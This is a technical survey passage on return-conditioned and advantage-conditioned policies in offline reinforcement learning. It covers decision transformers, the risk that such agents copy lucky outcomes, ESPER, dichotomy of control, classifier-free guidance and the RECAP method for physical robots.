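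The small network's performance depended heavily on its size and regularisation. Wider networks than reinforcement learning normally uses often performed better, probably because the policy has to represent poor behaviour for low commands as well as good behaviour for high ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, helped on a small set of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen but hurt on a large Hopper dataset produced by two policies. Emmons and colleagues think earlier work may not have properly explored combining high capacity with regularisation. That could help explain why Kumar and colleagues got weak results when they conditioned on returns without a value function.

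Comparing prediction errors on held-out data, normally an easy way to choose such settings in supervised learning, was unreliable here. In the kitchen tasks, different settings had nearly identical errors, but their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Someone tuning the network may therefore need to test it in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

The type of command mattered too. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, the network averaged 53.5 when commanded to reach a location and 25.6 when commanded to earn a reward. The goal version slightly exceeded CQL's published average of 50.6, even though these tasks benefit from combining parts of different trajectories. However, the comparison favours the goal version, because the researchers gave it information about what earned a reward.

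Even the command may be unnecessary when the data contain enough good trajectories. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the decision transformer with filtered cloning, which trained a small network to copy the best 10% of trajectories. On D4RL, again with all rewards moved to the end of the episode, filtered cloning averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the decision transformer and 40.8 for CQL. Its lead over the transformer is within the variation between runs, but the transformer took about three times as long to train.

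Their explanation is simplest for tasks that end in success or failure. In those tasks, the return only marks which trajectories were good, so discarding the failures gives the network the same information. But a decision transformer trained on only the best trajectories averaged just 72.9, which led Omori and colleagues to suggest that decision transformers do learn something from the poorer ones.

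### One model for 41 games

The best evidence for the transformer comes from a much larger experiment. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single model on 41 Atari games. The data covered 4.1 billion steps, recorded as deep Q-networks improved from beginner to expert play.

With so many games, choosing a suitable target return for each one by hand would be awkward. Lee and colleagues therefore had the model propose its own. They changed the order of the tokens so that each return comes after the observation, and trained the model to predict the return as well as the action. For any situation, the model then gives a probability P(R | history) for each return R from −20 to 100. Most of this probability falls on ordinary returns, because most of the recorded play was not expert play. Before drawing a command, the program tilts the distribution towards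 high returns:

P(R | expert, history) ∝ P(R | history) exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)).

Here R_low is −20, R_high is 100 and κ, which sets the strength of the tilt, is 10. Suppose the model gives a return of 10 a probability of 0.9 and a return of 40 a probability of 0.1. The tilt multiplies the odds of the higher return by e^2.5, or about 12, so the agent samples 40 as its command about 58% of the time. A return with zero probability under the model stays at zero. The tilt therefore favors high returns that are still plausible according to the data.

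This is the exponential formula from the derivation of reward-conditioned policies, with β equal to 12. But Lee and colleagues apply it to a distribution that depends on the current situation, and they draw a new command at every step instead of counting down from a fixed target. Drawing 128 returns from the model and using the highest was simpler and worked about as well.

The largest model had 200 million parameters and reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the play it had learned from. Both figures are averages across games, excluding the top and bottom quarters of scores. The model beat the same kind of transformer trained without return commands on 31 of the 41 games. Networks trained separately for each game still performed better overall.

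The decision transformer's performance rose steadily as it grew from 10 million to 200 million parameters, while CQL did not improve with larger networks. The decision transformer also adapted best to five new games, given a small amount of data from each. A 40-million-parameter decision transformer trained on all the data outperformed a cloning transformer trained on only the best 10%, in contrast to Omori's later results for cloning. Poor episodes may be more useful when the data are this large and varied.

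These results support the claim that sequence models benefit from scale, but they don't isolate the cause. The CQL networks were convolutional, a standard design for images, so they differed from the decision transformer in both architecture and training method. Lee and colleagues also trained the largest model only once because of the cost, although five runs of the 40-million-parameter version gave fairly similar scores.

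### Where sequence models stand in 2026

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent comparison in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They tested ten methods on robot control and navigation, and five of those on Atari. They used 114 datasets in total and tried about 200 settings for most pairs of method and dataset. A score of 1 means the agent matched the average return in its training data.

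The decision transformer did best on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, scoring 0.75 against 0.69 for filtered cloning and 0.57 for the value-based method IQL. In AntMaze it scored 0.56, about level with IQL's 0.57. Action Chunking with Transformers, which imitates short sequences of actions and uses neither a return command nor a value function, led overall on control tasks and scored 0.88 in AntMaze. CQL, the method the decision transformer was originally meant to beat, came last.

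On Atari the order was different, with filtered cloning first, followed by ordinary cloning, CQL and the decision transformer. Chen and colleagues had found filtered cloning weak on Atari, perhaps partly because they ran it with the decision transformer's settings, while Omi and colleagues tuned it separately. The new Atari datasets had only 100,000 states per game, about a thousandth of what Lee and colleagues used, so the experiments do not test the argument about scale.

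Rankings like these depend heavily on which datasets a study includes. Omi and colleagues found a set of ten control datasets on which the decision transformer came first by a clear margin. When they drew random sets of twelve, the number used in the original robot experiments, a method other than the overall leader came first about 24% of the time. No family of methods is best everywhere, and small differences between averages, including those in the 2021 papers, are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

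Some researchers now keep the transformer but change or supplement the return command. *IPD* (2026) adds guidance from a value function and reports better D4RL results than most value-based and transformer methods. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a return is an ambiguous command because very different futures can produce the same return. Its model instead conditions on a learned prediction of the future, and uses value estimates when adapting to a new task.

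Most of these benchmarks also involve little or no randomness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out that earlier offline methods were tested mainly on deterministic robot tasks and on Atari games, which are nearly deterministic. High scores there are therefore weak evidence about how well return commands work when outcomes depend on chance.

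## The case against: high returns can come from luck

The strongest objection to return commands is that an agent may copy a bad decision that once happened to turn out well. This error remains even with unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly.

### What a command selects for

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out this ideal case in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy chose action a in state s, and let R be the commanded return. Training teaches the network P(a | s, R), the behaviour function without the horizon.

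One can write the probability of taking action a and then earning R in two ways:

P(R | s) × P(a | s, R) = μ(a | s) × P(R | s, a).

Dividing by P(R | s) gives Bayes' rule, and with it the learned policy:

π(a | s, R) = μ(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

The learned policy is therefore the behaviour policy multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is above 1 if action a makes a return of R more likely than it usually is in that state, and below 1 if it makes R less likely. The formula does not include the action's average return, which a value-based agent would use to compare actions.

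Chance does no harm when it affects all actions alike, but it causes a problem when a worse action has more variable returns. Suppose action A returns 2 or 4 and action B returns 1 or 3, each with equal probability. A command for 4 always selects A, which also has the higher average. But if B returned 5 or −5 instead, a command for 5 would always select B, although B averages 0 and A averages 3.

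A related approach called control as inference runs into the same problem. It treats decision-making as a question about probabilities: if the agent acts optimally from now on, which action is it probably taking? Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that exact answers to this question favour risk in stochastic environments. An ordinary value function adds the immediate reward r to the average value of the next state, V(s′). Exact inference replaces that average, giving

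r + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)],

where E is the expected value and τ is a positive setting called the temperature. Suppose that τ is 1 and the immediate rewards are zero. A safe action leads to a state worth −1, while a risky one leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10. The risky action averages −5, but the formula values it at about −0.7, which is better than −1. In effect, the calculation assumes that the agent can influence its luck. The usual correction is to require that the solution keep the environment's true probabilities. Plain return conditioning has no such correction.

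### A gamble that more data cannot fix

*You Can't Count on Luck* gives the standard illustration. The agent chooses once among three actions. Action a₂ always pays 1. Action a₁ is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. Action a₀ is another gamble with a negative average, and it never pays exactly 1. The behaviour policy chose each action a third of the time.

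Half of all recorded episodes earned a reward of 1. The formula then gives the following policy for an agent commanded to earn 1:

| Action | Behaviour policy | Chance of earning 1 | Learned policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| a₁ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| a₂ | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

The agent gambles a third of the time, so its average reward is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17. It could have earned 1 every time by choosing a₂.

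Commanding a different return makes things worse. The safe action, a₂, always earns 1, so any other reward in the data came from a gamble on a₁, and an agent commanded to earn that reward will always gamble. More data doesn't help either, since it only makes the estimate of one third more precise. The underlying problem is that the episodes that earned 1 include every gamble on a₁ that succeeded and none that failed, so a₁ looks as safe as a₂ in those episodes.

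The size of the error depends on the behaviour policy. With the same environment and command, if that policy had chosen a₁ 90% of the time and a₂ 10% of the time, the agent would gamble on 82% of its attempts and average about −1.9.

A decision transformer trained on 100,000 steps of this task averaged −0.02 over three runs, even with the best target return found. That is close to the theoretical figure, given the variation between runs. CQL, the value-based method from the earlier comparisons, earned the full 1.0.

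They also tested two games in which the randomness is less artificial. One is a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, in which the agent slides numbered tiles around a board to combine them, and new tiles appear in random places. The agent earns 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The decision transformer succeeded 57% of the time and CQL 70%. The decision transformer performed the same whether it was trained on 5% or all of the five million recorded steps.

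The evidence from the other game, Connect Four, is less clear. The opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. An agent could win reliably by playing well, or win quickly, with luck, by stacking pieces on the right. Half the data came from a player that always stacked on the right. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, a small return-conditioned network averaged only 0.24, but the decision transformer averaged 0.80, ahead of CQL's 0.61. According to the paper's discussion, return-conditioned agents could not exceed 0.2, which is close to the small network's score but not the transformer's. Value learning is therefore not always better in practice when outcomes depend on chance. Neither CQL nor the decision transformer matched ESPER, a method from the same paper that uses expected returns as commands and averaged 0.99.

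### How close to deterministic is close enough?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a guarantee for return-conditioned policies, again assuming unlimited data and a perfect network. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's trajectories earn exactly the commanded return.
- **Near determinism:** each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else happening is at most ε.
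- **Consistency:** the command falls by the reward received at each step, as in the countdown used by upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, then

average commanded return − average achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

The starting state may still be random. If ε is zero and the command equals the best achievable return, the agent acts optimally.

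The guarantee weakens quickly once there is any randomness. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and a highest possible return of 10, and 10% of trajectories earned the commanded return. If something unusual happens on at most 1% of steps, the bound is 0.01 × 12 × 100 = 12. No agent can fall short by more than 10, so this bound guarantees nothing. If something unusual happens on at most 0.1% of steps, the bound is 1.2, which is useful.

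The longer the episode, the rarer unusual events must be for the guarantee to hold. With α still at 0.1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most a tenth of the highest possible return requires that an unusual event occur on no more than one step in 1,200 when the episode has 10 steps. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the length of the Swimmer task, the limit is one step in 120,000. An agent may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

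The term 1/α appears because luck can be common among successful trajectories even when it is rare overall. With 10 steps and ε at 1%, up to about 10% of trajectories contain an unusual event. If only 10% earned the commanded return, all of them could have depended on such an event. This is a problem when commanding high returns, because the highest returns tend to be the rarest in the data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used small examples to show that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. In one, action a₁ always gives a reward of 0.99, while a₂ gives 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. An agent commanded to get a return of 1 always chooses a₂, because a₁ never gives 1, so it averages 0.01 instead of 0.99. Lowering the command to 0.99 would fix this, because the agent would then always choose a₁.

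Their next example has no such fix. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. Action a₁ pays 1 with a probability of 99%, but the behaviour policy rarely chose it. Action a₂ pays 1 with a probability of only 1%, and the behaviour policy nearly always chose it. In 10,000 typical episodes, the counts would be:

| Action | Times chosen | Times it paid 1 | Times it paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 100 | 99 | 1 |
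| a₂ | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

Each action produced half of the successes, so an agent commanded to earn 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. The only other return in the data is 0, and a command for 0 makes the agent choose a₂ almost always. No command gets the agent close to the 0.99 that a₁ averages. A value-based agent would compare a₁'s 99 successes in 100 attempts with a₂'s 99 in 9,900 and choose a₁.

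The command still helped a great deal, since the behaviour policy succeeded only about 2% of the time. The example shows that a well-chosen command does not always yield the best policy, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that conditioning on success improves on the data.

### Which outcomes an agent can deliver every time

*You Can't Count on Luck* contains a theorem about goals of any kind, including returns and final states. A goal is *consistently achievable* if an agent commanded to reach it always does so. Assume that the goal occurs in the data and that the agent has learned the action probabilities perfectly. The theorem then states that a goal z is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step t,

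P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal z reached).

The left side is the probability of the next state given the history so far. The right side is the same probability, calculated only over trajectories that went on to reach the goal. If the two are equal, the successful trajectories involved no unusual luck.

In the main step of the proof, the agent chooses its actions with the same probabilities as in the successful trajectories. If the environment also responds as it did in those trajectories, the agent's new trajectories follow the same distribution as the successful ones, all of which reached the goal. This condition fails in the gambling example because only half of all gambles on a₁ pay 1, while every gamble on a₁ in the selected episodes did.

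In a deterministic environment the condition always holds, because outcomes don't depend on luck. In a stochastic one, changing the type of goal may not help. A final state can also depend on chance, so an agent commanded to reach a certain place may copy a route that worked only by luck.

An earlier version of the proof assumed that the agent needed only the current state, but *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) gave a counterexample. The corrected theorem requires a policy that remembers everything since the start of the episode, which is why the formula includes the history. A transformer with a long enough context can do this, but a small network that receives only the current state generally cannot. In the ESPER paper's own tests, however, policies without memory still worked well with the method.

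The theorem sets a strict standard, since the agent must reach the goal every time. An agent can fall short of it and still be doing the best it can, for example if its only available action earns 1 one time in a hundred. Luck is harmful when it leads the agent to prefer a worse action, as it can. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* attributes such failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the quantity that the evaluation measures. In the gambling example, success is defined as earning exactly 1, but the evaluation measures average earnings.

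### How far the defence holds

Defenders of return commands can reply that many tasks, like most of the benchmarks in the previous section, involve little chance. Theory gives this reply some support. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) proved that these methods behave nearly optimally when the environment's transition probabilities are close enough to deterministic. The learned policies also change continuously around the deterministic case, so a very small amount of chance does not cause a sudden collapse. Similarly, the bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shrinks to zero along with ε if α and H stay fixed.

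But many tasks outside simulators may not be close enough to deterministic. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives driving and conversation as examples of tasks that are stochastic in practice. Other people's choices are unpredictable, and anything relevant that the agent cannot observe looks like chance to it.

Defenders can also point out that the agent keeps reacting to what happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a decision transformer does not produce a complete plan at the start, so it can adjust after bad luck.

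This helps with later decisions but does not undo an earlier bad choice. The gambling agent makes only one decision, so it has no later ones to adjust. In longer tasks, the countdown is already part of the theorem's assumptions, so the weak guarantees above apply to agents that react as they go. The decision transformer that did poorly at *2048* also reacted to every new tile. The countdown can even encourage more gambling. If an agent commanded to earn 1 loses 6, its remaining target becomes 7, which perhaps only another gamble can reach.

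Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested agents trained on three simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, adding random noise to some of their actions during evaluation. When the training data were good and moderate noise affected a quarter of the steps, the decision transformer lost about as much performance as CQL. With poorer data and larger noise on half the steps, CQL lost less.

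The first of these results supports the claim that return-conditioned agents can react to surprises. It is less relevant to the critics' main point, because the noise appeared only during evaluation. The training data came from deterministic simulations, so the agents could not have learned from trajectories that succeeded through lucky transitions.

Rawat's survey includes a test in which outcomes in the training data depend partly on chance. A simulated retailer starts with 30 units of perishable stock and sets a price from 1 to 10 in each of 20 periods. Sales are random, but higher prices reduce demand on average, and the general level of demand shifts unpredictably among four regimes. Each unit left unsold at the end costs the retailer 2. The problem is small enough to solve exactly by dynamic programming, and the optimal policy earns 192.4 on average.

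Rawat trained each method on 500 episodes and repeated the experiment 20 times. In the main version, the recorded prices came from a nearly optimal policy with some random variation. In another version, 90% of the recorded prices were completely random. The table gives each method's average return as a share of the optimum.

| Method | Nearly optimal data | Nearly random data |
|---|---|---|
| Small return-conditioned network | 97.0% | 86% |
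| Behavioural cloning, no command | 96.8% | 95–97% |
| Decision transformer | 96.3% | 86% |
| CQL | 92.6% | about 92% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 24.7% | 17–27% |

On the nearly optimal data, the return-conditioned methods came close to the optimum even though demand was random. They did better than CQL and far better than fitted Q-iteration, a value-based method with no protection against overestimating the value of actions. An unpredictable environment is therefore not enough reason to expect value learning to perform better.

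However, these results do not show that the commands were useful. Behavioural cloning did about as well without them, since copying the recorded policy is enough when that policy is already nearly optimal. The small network's lead over cloning was roughly the size of the standard error, and the decision transformer scored slightly lower than cloning, although Rawat's discussion describes both as improvements on it.

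The nearly random data are a harder test, because the agent has to work out which of the recorded prices were good. When commanded to get a high return, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86%. Cloning, which uses no command, stayed above 95% because the most common price in each demand regime was still a good one.

This is what the critics would predict if the highest returns in the data came partly from strong demand. But Rawat attributes the result to the nearly random data, which contained too few good examples to guide an agent asked for a high return. The command was modest, at about 184, slightly less than the optimal policy earns on average. Rawat also cautions that return commands may work less well over longer horizons or with worse recorded policies. Repeating the test with the same prices but demand fixed at its average would help separate the effect of luck from the effect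 of scarce data.

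## The middle position: commanding expected outcomes with the help of value estimates

A return depends on both the agent's behaviour and chance. Several methods keep the command but have it describe the expected outcome, so that a lucky episode and an unlucky one with the same behaviour get the same label. This requires a value estimate, which is an estimate of how well each behaviour does on average.

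Schmidhuber outlined the simplest version in 2019. The program keeps a running average of the immediate reward for each state-action pair. When it builds a training example, it uses the sum of these averages as the desired return, instead of the sum of the rewards the agent received. In the gambling example, every gamble on a₁ then has the label −2.5, whatever its outcome, so an agent commanded to get a return of 1 chooses only the safe action.

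Averaging immediate rewards is enough when chance affects only the rewards, but not when it affects the next state. *Dichotomy of Control* gives an example of the second case. One action leads to a return of 100 with a probability of 1% and to nothing otherwise, so it averages 1. The other action always earns 10. The label for the first action should be 1, but averaging immediate rewards does not produce it, because the reward in the lucky state is always 100. Schmidhuber proposed finding such labels by dynamic programming and acknowledged that this brings back central parts of traditional reinforcement learning.

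### ESPER: averaging over similar behaviour

ESPER, the method introduced in *You Can't Count on Luck*, sorts trajectories into clusters that reflect how the agent behaved, then averages the returns in each cluster. This avoids dynamic programming. The sorting is difficult because it must not depend on luck. If a cluster contained only winning gambles, its average would be as misleading as a single lucky return.

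The first phase trains three networks together. A clustering network reads a whole trajectory and assigns it to a cluster I. An action predictor uses the current state and the cluster to predict the agent's action, and a transition predictor uses the history and the cluster to predict the next state. The clustering network and the action predictor minimise

−β₁ log p(aₜ | sₜ, I) + β₂ log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, I),

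where β₁ and β₂ are positive settings. The first term favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. The second penalises clusters that help to predict the environment's response. Meanwhile, the transition predictor learns to predict that response as well as it can, which is why the training is called adversarial. Without the first term, the clustering network could put every trajectory in the same cluster, which would give away nothing about luck but nothing about behaviour either. If training succeeds, the clusters satisfy the condition for consistently achievable goals from the previous section.

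In the second phase, another network learns to predict the return given the cluster. Its loss is the squared error, so its best prediction is the cluster's average return. The third phase trains an ordinary command-conditioned policy, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

The table shows the average return on each task over three runs, with standard deviations. The best possible average is 1 on every task, and the command-conditioned agents received the target return that worked best for them.

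| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | −0.02 ± 0.24 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.05 |
| CQL | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.09 |
| ESPER | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

ESPER used the same transformer and training code as the decision transformer, so its better results are good evidence that the new labels help. Its lead over CQL on *2048* is less certain, because there were only three runs and their results varied a fair amount. In a further test on the gambling task, which compared agents trained with different settings, those whose clusters helped the transition predictor earned less, which supports the explanation.

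ESPER has practical weaknesses. It needs a reasonably accurate transition predictor, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. *Dichotomy of Control* raises two further objections. ESPER's adversary checks only the next state, so the clusters may still contain information about lucky rewards. Two very different behaviours can also have the same average return, in which case a single command produces a mixture of both.

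### Dichotomy of control: a command without news of luck

The method in *Dichotomy of Control* replaces the return with a learned code z, a list of numbers that a network computes from the later part of a trajectory. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and z, under the constraints

MI(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

Mutual information (MI) is zero when knowing one quantity does not help predict the other. The code can therefore describe what the agent will do, but not how the environment will respond.

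Nobody can write such a code by hand, so the program draws many candidates, estimates the average return of each with a value function V(z), and gives the policy the best one. If the constraints hold and the networks have learned perfectly, the policy's average return under z is exactly V(z).

One test used the example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues in which the better action is rare in the data and no return command works well. Return conditioning again chose each action about half the time, while dichotomy of control came close to the best possible result. On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, dichotomy of control did about as well as the decision transformer when the recorded play was fairly good, and better when more of the recorded actions were random. It still could not combine good parts of different trajectories.

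### Asking for a better action than usual

A command can also specify an advantage, as in the RCP-A version of reward-conditioned policies. A newer form reduces the command to a yes-or-no label. A value function is used to estimate the advantage of every recorded action, and actions above a threshold are labeled "better". The policy trains on all the data with this label as an input, and at run time the input is always "better".

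Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, worked out what kind of policy this produces and how to strengthen the effect of the label. Let π_ref be the policy that produced the data, and let I mean that an action counts as better. They start from the policy

π̂(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × p(I | s, a)^β,

where β is zero or more. If p(I | s, a) never falls as the advantage rises, this policy is at least as good as π_ref, a type of result that the next section takes up. Bayes' rule then gives

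p(I | s, a) = p(I | s) × π_ref(a | I, s) / π_ref(a | s).

The factor p(I | s) is the same for every action, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves

π̂(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × [π_ref(a | I, s) / π_ref(a | s)]^β.

Supervised learning can train both policies on the right, one without the label and one with it. Setting β to 0 gives plain behavioural cloning, and setting it to 1 gives the policy commanded to be "better". A larger β exaggerates the difference between the two policies.

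The same example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Action a₁ succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only about 1% of the data, while a₂ succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the rest. Suppose that the label I simply marks success:

| β | Weight of a₁ | Weight of a₂ | Chance of choosing a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.01 | 50% |
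| 2 | 0.01 × 0.99² | 0.99 × 0.01² | 99% |

A β of 2 nearly solves the problem, but the exponent only strengthens the preference already built into the label. If the label marked episodes that earned 5, and only a gamble that loses on average ever earned 5, every positive β would favour the gamble. The label has to be based on the advantage, so the method generally needs a value function.

### From the formula to a robot's movements

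Robot actions are continuous, and many recent robot policies produce them with diffusion or a related technique called flow matching. The policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action in a series of small steps. At each step, a diffusion network estimates the direction in which the log-probability of the action rises fastest, written ∇ log π. Taking logarithms turns the products in the formula into sums:

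∇ log π̂(a | s) = ∇ log π_ref(a | s) + β [∇ log π_ref(a | I, s) − ∇ log π_ref(a | s)].

The program runs the network twice at each step, with and without the label, and multiplies the difference by β. This is *classifier-free guidance*, which image generators use to make pictures follow a text prompt more closely. A single network can handle both cases if training sometimes leaves out the label. Frans and colleagues, who called their method CFGRL, left it out for 10% of examples. CFGRL's users can adjust β at run time, whereas comparable methods must be retrained for each setting.

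They compared CFGRL with other ways of turning a value function into a policy on 17 simulated tasks, giving every method the same value function. CFGRL had the highest or joint-highest average on 13 of them. On one robot-arm task it succeeded 50% of the time, against 16% for the next best method, a diffusion version of *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR). AWR trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage.

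The theory does not fully explain why increasing β could improve performance in Frans and colleagues' experiments. The label marked every action whose estimated advantage was zero or more, so p(I | s, a) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a higher power changes nothing.

Another version needs no value function and uses a goal state as the command. The ratio of the two policies is then proportional to the chance of reaching the goal after each action. With β set to 3, the success rate rose from 13% to 37% for moving a cube using camera images, and from 4% to 30% in the largest maze of the simplest type. Every method stayed near zero on some of the hardest tasks. All the experiments were simulated.

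### RECAP: advantage labels on physical robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence then applied advantage conditioning to physical robots, using a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). RECAP trains a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots.

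For each new task, the robot practises and a person marks every attempt as a success or a failure. An expert may also take over by remote control to correct a mistake. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. The value of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left until success, and it is very low where failure is likely.

A second, smaller network learns to predict this value from the images and the instruction. It divides the possible returns into 201 ranges and learns to predict which range each recorded attempt's return fell into. This is supervised learning from complete attempts, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-learning-style value function could do better in principle, but they found their version simple and highly reliable.

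The advantage of an action compares the predictions before and after the next 50 steps:

A = (rewards over 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose the network predicts 400 steps to success now and 330 steps after the next 50. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. The threshold for a positive label varies by task. During practice, about 40% of the robot's actions usually meet it. For folding T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, the researchers raised the threshold so that only about 10% qualified. They labelled all expert corrections as positive.

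The label enters the model as a short piece of text stating whether the advantage is positive or negative. Amin and colleagues omitted it 30% of the time during training, which makes guidance possible. They mostly used a β of 1 and relied on the threshold, because strong guidance could make the robot's movements too aggressive. When they did use guidance, they kept β between about 1.5 and 2.5.

They tested the method on a two-armed robot. The table compares the final model with the same model before practice, when it had learned only from demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

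| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice with RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled |

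The final success rate was at least about 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping. Throughput on box assembly fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. Each round on that task included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with expert corrections.

Expert corrections cannot explain all of the improvement, because the T-shirt task used none. The robot made 300 attempts at that task in each of two rounds. In another test without corrections, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

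The researchers also compared ways of learning from the same practice data on the T-shirt task. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly, and PPO, the policy gradient method from earlier comparisons, was also far behind RECAP. Amin and colleagues point out that AWR largely ignores actions with low advantage, while the labelled policy learns from them too. PPO works best with fresh data, and here its training was stable only when the researchers kept its updates very small. They did not compare RECAP with a model commanded to achieve a particular return, so the experiment does not measure how much advantage labels improve on return commands.

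RECAP also removes only some of the effect of luck. The value network averages over many attempts, but each label depends on what happened in a single stretch of 50 steps. If a shirt happens to fall flat, a careless movement may get a positive label. In the initial training, the label depended on the outcome of the whole remaining episode, which Amin and colleagues describe as a noisier estimate. A stricter threshold can make the problem worse, because a larger share of the actions that pass it may have scored high by luck.

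### Tests by other groups in 2026

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for robots that need to recover from mistakes. The command is a number from 0 to 1, and at run time it is always 1. In training, successful movements and effective corrections get the label 1, while the mistakes that made a correction necessary get 0. In attempts that failed completely, the early steps keep some value, because the robot may have approached the object correctly before dropping it.

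They compared this method with their own reproduction of RECAP, without its rounds of practice. Both started from the same robot model and used 100 recorded recoveries per task. The tasks were pouring water and folding a towel, with ten trials per task in each condition:

| Average success rate | Original model | RECAP reproduction | RePO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 35% | 75% | 70% |
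| With a person disturbing the task | 20% | 60% | 65% |

The two new methods differ by one trial in 20 in each condition, so neither is clearly better. The results suggest that advantage labels work outside the company that developed RECAP. But the original model had learned only from successful demonstrations, so part of the improvement may come from the additional data.

A towel-folding test separates the two effects for RePO-VLA. With the same 200 recorded recoveries, the robot succeeded 20% of the time without the value input and 70% of the time with it, whether or not there were disturbances. The mixed data was therefore of little use without labels marking which parts were good.

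Changing the command on a trained robot had a smaller effect. The robot folded the towel in 22 of 30 trials when the command was 1, and in 14 of 30 when it was 0. The high command probably helped, but the robot was not following the command closely, since it still succeeded in nearly half its trials when commanded to act badly.

The value labels also required enough data to be useful. With 50 recoveries per task, the full method succeeded in 30% of disturbed trials across four tasks, while a simpler version that learned from demonstrations and corrections without value labels succeeded in 37.5%. On the two tasks tested with 200 recoveries, the full method reached 75%, compared with 40% for the simpler version trained on 50.

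RECAP explores little beyond what the robot already does, a weakness that Amin and colleagues acknowledged and that *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addressed. Kong and colleagues grouped human demonstrations into six clusters by their video features and trained the robot to act in the style of a given cluster. Varying the commanded style during practice made the robot try different approaches. A separate network learned from rewards which style to choose in each situation.

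They added these commands to Evo-RL, which alternates between practice and offline training as RECAP does. With only 20 practice attempts per task in each round, success on folding clothes rose from 90% to 95%, and the average improvement over four tasks was about 6 percentage points. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the rise on folding clothes is one more success. The clusters describe behaviour, as in ESPER, but the clustering step does not remove the effects of luck.

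### The cost of bringing value estimates back

Upside-down reinforcement learning was attractive partly because it did not predict rewards. These methods mostly give up that benefit by replacing recorded returns with estimates of expected return or advantage, which can be wrong. If the value network overestimates the value of an action, the policy learns to produce that action when commanded to do well, even if the policy's own training works perfectly. The improvement guarantee behind CFGRL assumes that the advantages are exact.

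How the value is estimated can greatly affect the success rate. In *RePO-VLA*, one setting controls how quickly the value of a failed attempt falls over time. Towel folding succeeded 70% of the time with the chosen setting, but only 40% with either a lower or a higher one.

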